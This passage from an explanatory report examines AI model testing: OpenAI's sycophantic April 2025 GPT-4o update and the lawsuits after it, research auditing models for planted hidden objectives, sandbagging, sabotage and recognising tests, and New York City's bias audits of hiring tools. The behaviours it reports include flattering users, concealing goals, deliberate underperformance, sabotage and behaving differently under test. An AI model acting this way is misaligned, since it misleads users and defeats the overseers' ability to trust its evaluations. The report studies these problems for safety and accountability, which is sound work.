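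The accounts differ on what the expert testers said. According to OpenAI, some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, warned more specifically that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

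OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name the person who made the final decision.

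Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI had expected users to find the change subtle, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night staff changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

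OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but it was sycophantic too. Altman publicly conceded that other recent updates besides HH had this fault, and the restored version was one of those he meant. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

### Two failures

The first failure was that OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed such an evaluation in 2022.

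A larger A/B test would not have shown why users preferred the new version. Suppose users prefer it in 52% of 10,000 side-by-side comparisons. The margin of error is about one percentage point, and with a million comparisons it falls to a tenth of a point. But if users prefer the new version because it flatters them, the more precise result only makes the company more confident in a bad release.

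OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training and looked at the same kind of data in its A/B tests. A model that had learned in training to get users' approval was likely to get it in the tests too, so the tests provided little independent check for that fault.

More offline tests would have had a similar problem. The 3/n limit on the failure rate covers only failures that the scoring rule counts. If a flattering answer counts as a pass, ten million passes set no limit on the rate of flattery. Testers would have needed different prompts, such as ones presenting a terrible business plan or a false belief that the user is proud of, and a scoring rule that rewarded the model for disagreeing when it should. They might also have needed longer conversations. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT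 changes over time.

The second failure was in the decision to release. A sycophancy score might not have stopped it, because OpenAI already had evaluations for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and used them more to track progress than to block launches. The company could have acted without a score, since its testers had noticed something, but it had no rule for what to do when their judgement conflicted with the test results.

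OpenAI's choice looks more reasonable in light of what it knew before the release. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and somebody will probably dislike the tone of any new version. If every vague objection could stop a release, OpenAI would release very little. But it could have asked the testers for examples and run a few hundred conversations in which agreeing with the user was the wrong answer. A few days' delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the change to be subtle.

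A release form like the insurance manager's might have forced that conversation. Somebody would have had to write under "known gaps" that OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy and that some expert testers thought the model was off, and then sign the release anyway.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its second account, OpenAI announced changes to both the tests and the decision:

- Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would become possible reasons to block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on imperfect measurements or on qualitative warnings, even when A/B results looked good.
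- The company would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and give hands-on testing more weight.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process, and staff would improve the other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who could give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

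The first promise is the most important, because it lets a tester's judgement outweigh favourable metrics. But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or how serious a warning had to be to stop a launch, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept it.

Later models improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in how the model handled simulated mental health crises, though it handled users' feelings of addiction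 to chatbots less well.

These results suggest that OpenAI took the fault seriously, but they don't show whether it had changed its decision rule. The best evidence of a change would be a launch that the company delayed because its testers objected, despite good numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such case, but they report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue growth and still block a bad release, but daily return was one of the measures that had favoured HH. OpenAI's release reviews of 2026 are more formal and are discussed later, with the laboratory safety cases.

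### The lawsuits

In April 2025, the people who could question OpenAI's decision were mostly its users, who could complain or leave. Plaintiffs have since brought many cases about ChatGPT's behaviour to the courts, which can require evidence and impose consequences.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists seven suits, brought by two legal groups, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of those groups, announced three more on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

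Over weeks of conversations, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a plaintiff in one of the seven lawsuits, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a former OpenAI safety researcher examined the logs and found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. In its April 2025 release tests, OpenAI did not count how often the model agreed with users or flattered them.

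The April update did not cause all the harm in these cases, since Raine died before its release, after using earlier versions of GPT-4o. Test results apply to particular versions, so a plaintiff who wants to use the HH results must show which version the injured person was using, or argue that earlier versions had the same fault as the April update.

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026, and it named Altman personally as well as the company. The state's consumer protection law allows this when an officer directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal newsletter by theinnovationattorney. Florida's main allegation about testing concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of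 necessary testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The attorney general makes these allegations "upon information and belief", without claiming first-hand knowledge, and relies heavily on press reports.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse the company of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They also say the risks to teenagers and the wider public were foreseeable. Nebraska is suing under two consumer protection laws and a law on designing online services for children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause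 on testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

OpenAI disputes that it is careless. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern incidents before then. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media had said the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

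The table separates the plaintiffs' allegations from OpenAI's defence and its admissions. No entry is a court finding.

| Issue | Allegation | OpenAI's defence | OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company tested too little and misled the public about it | It builds in protections and keeps improving them | It had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
| Knowledge | It knew for years that ChatGPT could give dangerous advice | It could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned | Some testers had warned that the April update felt off |
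| Vulnerable users | ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and delusions | Newer models have stronger safeguards | Safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations |

OpenAI made the defence about the gunman in a suit over a shooting in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case and also argued that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

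### Care and knowledge

A negligence case generally depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. Test records are relevant to both care and foreseeability. OpenAI can use the April records to show that it checked the update in several ways and withdrew it within days, but a plaintiff can use them to argue that staff saw a problem and the company released the update anyway.

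The disagreement about the testers' warning could therefore matter a great deal in court. If the testers only disliked the tone, OpenAI had little reason to expect harm. If they had a Slack channel about sycophancy, the company knew about the fault that later made it withdraw the update. Even then, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen serious injury from the fault, and that the fault contributed to the injury in the case.

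Older tests can also be evidence of what a company knew. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her results cannot show how GPT-4o behaved five years later, but a lawyer could use them to argue that OpenAI knew which questions to test.

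In the autumn before the April update, researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed anyone, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious about an update whose test results included more frequent return visits.

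Being open with the public carries a similar risk. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. The Florida Attorney General quotes this warning as evidence that the company had known of the danger for years. OpenAI could reply that it didn't conceal the risk, since it published the warning, and that a company can know about a general limitation without knowing what a particular user is planning. Florida would presumably answer that few ChatGPT users read technical reports, and that the advertisements it cites contained no such warning.

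Testing less, or writing less down, would be a poor defence against these suits, though a company's lawyers might think it safer. Florida lists the lack of adequate safety testing among OpenAI's unfair practices, and the eight states object to the company's assurances about testing. A company with no records would struggle to answer either charge, and a court might still decide that it should have known about the danger.

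Records of how the company responded to a warning are more useful to it than good test scores. If OpenAI had written down the testers' objection, investigated it and explained why it considered the risk acceptable, it could defend that reasoning even if the decision turned out badly. Its public account gives only users' approval as its reason for releasing the update. State attorneys general may learn more about how the company handles such risks. In *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, Miller (2026) reports that they were demanding internal documents from OpenAI in June, including on the safety of minors.

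## The model with a hidden objective: what testing from outside can miss

A suitable test would probably have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Testers face a harder problem if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model may pass even if it has a hidden objective, a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it doesn't disclose. A developer that says its model has no hidden objective makes an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property. Researchers study how well audits can support such claims by planting an objective in a model and seeing whether other people can find it.

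### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the secret goal of pleasing reward models, the automated scorers that grade a model's answers during training. They trained it on documents describing this behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the goal when people tried to make it confess.

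The goal produced dozens of odd habits. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An auditor could easily notice several of these habits without working out the single motive behind them.

Four teams audited the model without knowing what objective its trainers had planted, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One technique was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into features that people can interpret. Seth and Sankarapu note in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that the teams with such tools did much better than the team with no access to the training data.

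Anthropic later explained that in its experiments with this model, the internal tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Independent auditors seldom have that data, and an objective that nobody planted may not come from any particular documents, so the experiments don't show that looking inside a model is enough to reveal its goals.

Four teams are also too few to estimate precisely how often such audits succeed. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%, even if all four teams had had the same access. Human auditors can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and pooling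 the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may be too high.

### What a clean result is worth

A model with a hidden objective could behave perfectly whenever it is under test. If it and a model with no hidden objective give the same answers to the same thousand questions, nobody can tell from the records which is which. Asking a million questions would not help, because the 3/n limit on the failure rate only covers behaviour under conditions like those of the test.

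*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this point. If a model can recognise evaluations, no finite number of behavioural tests can uniquely establish whether it is aligned, meaning whether it has the goals its developers intended. The theorem still allows tests to provide some evidence, since a real model may conceal its objective badly.

How much evidence they provide depends on the audit's miss rate, the probability m that it fails to find a hidden objective that is there. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model has one, and the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9):

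| Miss rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The developer can't learn how often audits miss hidden objectives from the model it is auditing, because it doesn't know whether that model has one. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting hidden objectives in models and counting how many the auditors find.

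Showing that something is present is much easier than showing that it is absent. One transcript of a model sabotaging a colleague's code shows that it can do so, but it could behave well in any number of transcripts without this proving that it never would.

### How often auditors succeed

Researchers have since run several other auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that hid their abilities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) planted a tendency to sabotage Anthropic's work. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

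| Game | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team, now allowed to train the models | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human with an AI agent | Classified 5 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | Surfaced 1 of 3 saboteurs |
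| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with ordinary chat | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best extra tool | Found it in 58% of runs |

These rates are hard to compare, partly because the models differed in how well they hid. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to conceal anything, and one of the models wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Their result still matters in practice, because Anthropic cites its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The result suggests that those audits would catch a saboteur that made no effort to hide.

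The AI agent failed there in summarizing its results, which would worry the insurance manager with the 98% pass rate. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual ones. But even the harmless models in the game often misbehaved in minor ways, so the average scores of two saboteurs looked normal, and the agent's overall reports left out the worst examples. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

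Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, set a harder task. A red team trained some models to sandbag, or do worse on tests than they could. These models stopped sandbagging when the prompt contained a password. Some imitated the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

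In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored a sandbagger's full performance on it, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before measuring dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. A developer can then report the higher score without having to claim that its model was hiding nothing. The method may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

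Sheshadri and colleagues' three best tools all worked from outside the model, which counts against expecting internal tools to solve the problem. In the most successful, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text. Without the usual chat format, it might reveal things it had learned to hide as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped in a few cases but gave little benefit overall. A technique meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have.

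The success rates also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. In the earlier calculation, a 22.2% success rate would reduce a 10% suspicion only to about 8%. Even that reduction is generous, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses.

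An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model in which nobody had planted a hidden quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor concluded that it had no hidden quirk only 8% of the time. Under two other prompts, the auditor reached that conclusion about half the time. When it raised a false alarm, it typically reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could describe almost any chatbot. If an auditor finds hidden goals in nine out of ten ordinary models, developers learn very little when it reports a hidden goal in theirs.

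### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

Researchers can score these games because they know what they planted, but planting an objective may make it unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 small models and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk using several training methods, and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

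Internal tools found the same quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had built it into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how an unplanned objective would arise. Quirks that one model had learned from another's answers were generally harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact differences may not carry over to commercial models, but a high success rate on one kind of planted objective is weak evidence about another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlate with how easily auditors find it, but does not show that one causes the other.

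The error could also run in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform has no need to reason about doing so, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that had worked out the strategy for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with naturally occurring ones.

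For these reasons, I would not turn a game's success rate into a probability that an audit would catch an unplanned objective.

The games are better at exposing how an audit can go wrong, such as through false alarms or misleading averages, before anyone relies on it. Finding every objective that its own designers planted is only a minimum requirement for an audit, and one that repeatedly misses them is a poor basis for claiming that a model has no hidden objective.

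### Models that recognise tests

A model can pass a test it would otherwise fail by recognising that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one record of each kind, all 12 would rank the test as more test-like roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each company did better than its older ones, and companies have released newer models since.

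These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit remarks about being in a test, but treats the count as a lower bound. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion with a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. It found signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in one test of destructive coding behaviour and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The tool sometimes invents details, so these percentages are rough.

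A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. But when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests. A developer would need to check whether this awareness affects behaviour for each model and each kind of test.

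*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Financial auditors similarly decline to give an opinion when they lack evidence. The developer then has no clean report to show a regulator, but the regulator learns that the model may have recognised the tests.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect evidence that behavioural testing can't provide. They call this the "audit gap", meaning the difference between the access to a model that legally accepted evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers have. Accountants use a similar term, the "expectation gap", for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements expect.

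They rank access on five levels, using a scale they credit to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

1. Behavioural: the auditor puts questions to the model and sees its outputs.
2. Outside-the-box: the auditor also sees documents, such as descriptions of the training data.
3. Grey-box: the auditor can examine activations and other internal records, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secure computers.
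4. White-box: the auditor has the full model, its training data and details of the training process.
5. State-embedded: a government body uses legal powers to get privileged access.

This scale is separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which come up later with audits of frontier developers. It also places training data above activations, although the data made the difference in Marks and colleagues' game. A single ranking can't show that an auditor might do better with the data but no activations than with activations but no data.

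The value of outside access was already disputed in 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit needed at least behavioural access, and that the results of such access were guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee is doubtful if a model can tell when it is being audited, because it may behave differently then.

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments from 2019 to early 2026, focusing on seven. A Green rating means that an independent verifier can routinely check the claims. Amber means that a verifier can check them partly or with special access, and Red means that verifiers generally lack the access they need.

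| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence presumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural and documents | Red |
| Singapore's generative AI framework and AI Verify toolkit | Behavioural | Green/Amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
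| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Behavioural | Amber |
| OECD's 2019 recommendation | Behavioural | Amber |

Singapore does best because its toolkit mostly concerns claims that testers can break into measurable parts, such as robustness to specified inputs or differences between demographic groups. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are enough to support these claims and to show that a model has a capability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive.

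This division is sensible, though its boundary is less clear than it looks. They also accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability. But "this model can't do more than X" is a claim of absence too, and Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models show how a model could defeat a test of it.

The ratings deserve less confidence than the underlying argument. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings are partly normative, since they had to judge what access verifiers should be able to get. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against primary legal text (Article 55, SB 53, Singapore's toolkit and China's interim measures on generative AI) and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They report four Red entries in the text, but their full table has three: a vetoed Californian bill, SB 53, and a group of EU AI Act articles that they did not check against the primary text.

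The ratings don't follow their own definition either. The Council of Europe's convention accepts behavioural evidence, and independent verifiers have behavioural access, so by the definition there is no gap and the rating should be Green. Seth and Sankarapu rate it Amber because they are comparing the available access with what they think the claims would require.

Much then depends on whether the laws make those claims. In Seth and Sankarapu's worked example, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to produce a transparency report on catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. They treat the absence of hidden objectives as an "implicit technical assumption" that would make the transparency report meaningful. A developer could reply that the law requires it to describe its risk assessment, and that an honest description could include the words "we cannot rule out a hidden objective".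 Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this. They note that regulators often settle for a documented process because complete verification is impossible, and that a company can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains.

### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to stop treating behavioural tests as proof of absence claims, and evaluators to add internal evidence to the voluntary checks they already run before a model's release. In their proposed pilot, a developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. It then supplies three kinds of evidence, each with a minimum standard:

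- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, must detect whether the relevant concept is present. Its AUROC must be at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios that it did not see in training. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.
- Activation patching replaces activations at a chosen place in the model to see which components produce the behaviour. Disabling them must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
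- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the internal structure became stronger during that training.

A verifier would reproduce the results on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if reproduction failed. An independent body could set minimum standards, and the developer and verifier could agree on stricter ones.

The pilot is an odd fit for the problem it is meant to address. "The model reliably refuses" is a claim about behaviour, so even good evidence for it wouldn't show that the model had no hidden objective. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody can label examples of an objective that nobody has thought of.

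A high AUROC can also be more reassuring than it should be. The 0.95 standard draws on a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch up to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

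Critics can also argue that internal methods are too immature for this role. The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues and from Szablewski and colleagues supports them, and so does Anthropic's more recent work. Auditors using its activation-translating tool found Marks and colleagues' hidden objective without the training data only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Seth and Sankarapu answer that their pilot is voluntary for this reason. They think probes and some patching are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They don't think the same of full patching on the largest models, or of comparisons that need access to the model before safety training, so one of their three kinds of evidence is not yet practical.

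Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could become as fragile as behavioural evidence. A probe may track something that merely accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model so that the probe's readings look right. They reply that agreement between three methods is more convincing than any one result. That would be true if the methods failed independently, but all three depend on the same definition of the behaviour, and the verifier reruns the developer's own code, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. Littlewood and Strigini found the same weakness in separately written versions of a program. Seth and Sankarapu say governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if the pilot doesn't produce reproducible evidence.

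Defenders of behavioural testing would already narrow the claims made for it. They say that good tests, set within a safety case, can support decisions about AI as they do in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu object that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures better, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen. The objection is fair if a safety case has to show that a model has no hidden objective. But a company can often argue instead that it has limited the damage a bad objective could do. An insurer can do this by giving its assistant no power to make payments or change policies, though it would still have to consider what the assistant could do through its answers alone.

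A company that wants to use an audit to claim that its model has no hidden objective could include the audit's track record in the document it signs. Under "evidence", it would state how many planted objectives the auditors had found in similar models and how many harmless models they had wrongly flagged. Under "known gaps", it would state how often the model appeared to recognise the tests. "We found no hidden objective, using a method that missed 42 of 100 planted ones" is less impressive than "the model has no hidden objective", but a regulator could check it and the person who signed it could defend it.

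## New York City's hiring-tool audits: one required calculation

Auditing a hiring tool under New York City's Local Law 144 is much simpler than looking for a hidden objective. The auditor calculates the share of applicants in each demographic group that the tool selected, then divides each share by the highest one. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

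### Who has to do what

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, define that condition narrowly. The employer must do one of three things:

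- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

If an employer gives a CV score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and the interview and past experience 30% each, the law applies. A second employer that buys the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each needs no audit, unless it also lets the score overrule other conclusions.

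The law covers early screening as well as the final hiring decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied yet. The law applies only to jobs at, or associated with, an office in the city.

The employer must ensure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty but may commission an audit for its customers to use. An auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

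Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on the employment section of its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group, and the date the employer started using the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The employer doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

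### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. With invented numbers:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.40/0.40 = 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 24 | 24/80 = 0.30 | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 |

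Members of group B were three-quarters as likely to be selected as members of group A. US regulators and courts often use the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The department's guidance says that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

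The ratio could also be due to chance. If the tool had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.81. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.75 runs from 0.50 to 1.13, so the result is also consistent with a tool that slightly favours group B. With 100 times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.78. The rules don't require an interval, and the department lets the auditor decide how much data is enough.

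Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show differences that don't appear in the separate figures. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women, men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do white and Black applicants. All those ratios are therefore 1.00, but white women and Black men have ratios of 0.60.

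Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit's ratio does not reflect this difference even though it is calculated correctly.

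### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculation doesn't measure how well the tool chooses employees. Software that picked at random from a large enough pool of applicants would have ratios close to 1.00. An employer needs other evidence to show that a high score predicts good work, and the rules don't require it.

The audits don't cover age or disability either. Wright and colleagues mention a case against iTutorGroup, which settled with the federal employment regulator in 2023 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Such a tool could still have excellent ratios for sex and race.

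The choice of data also affects the result. Auditors normally use records of how the tool has treated real applicants, and several employers can pool their records, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. If the employer in the table pooled its data with companies that had selected 4,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 3,200 of 8,000 from group B, the combined ratio would be almost exactly 1.00, compared with 0.75 for the employer alone. An employer that contributes its own records can rely on the pooled audit.

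When there are too few records, auditors can use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where that data came from. Auditors leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race, because the city forbids guessing. The employer must publish how many applicants were left out for this reason.

An audit is valid for a year, and the rules don't cover changes to the tool within that year. A vendor could retrain its model the day after the audit, and the employer could keep displaying the old ratios. Under the insurance manager's release form, a new model would have been a reason to reconsider.

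### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues studied compliance a few months after enforcement began. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list of 511 that included leading internship providers and companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked the students' findings and wrote to employers for corrections.

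| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a New York City job open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
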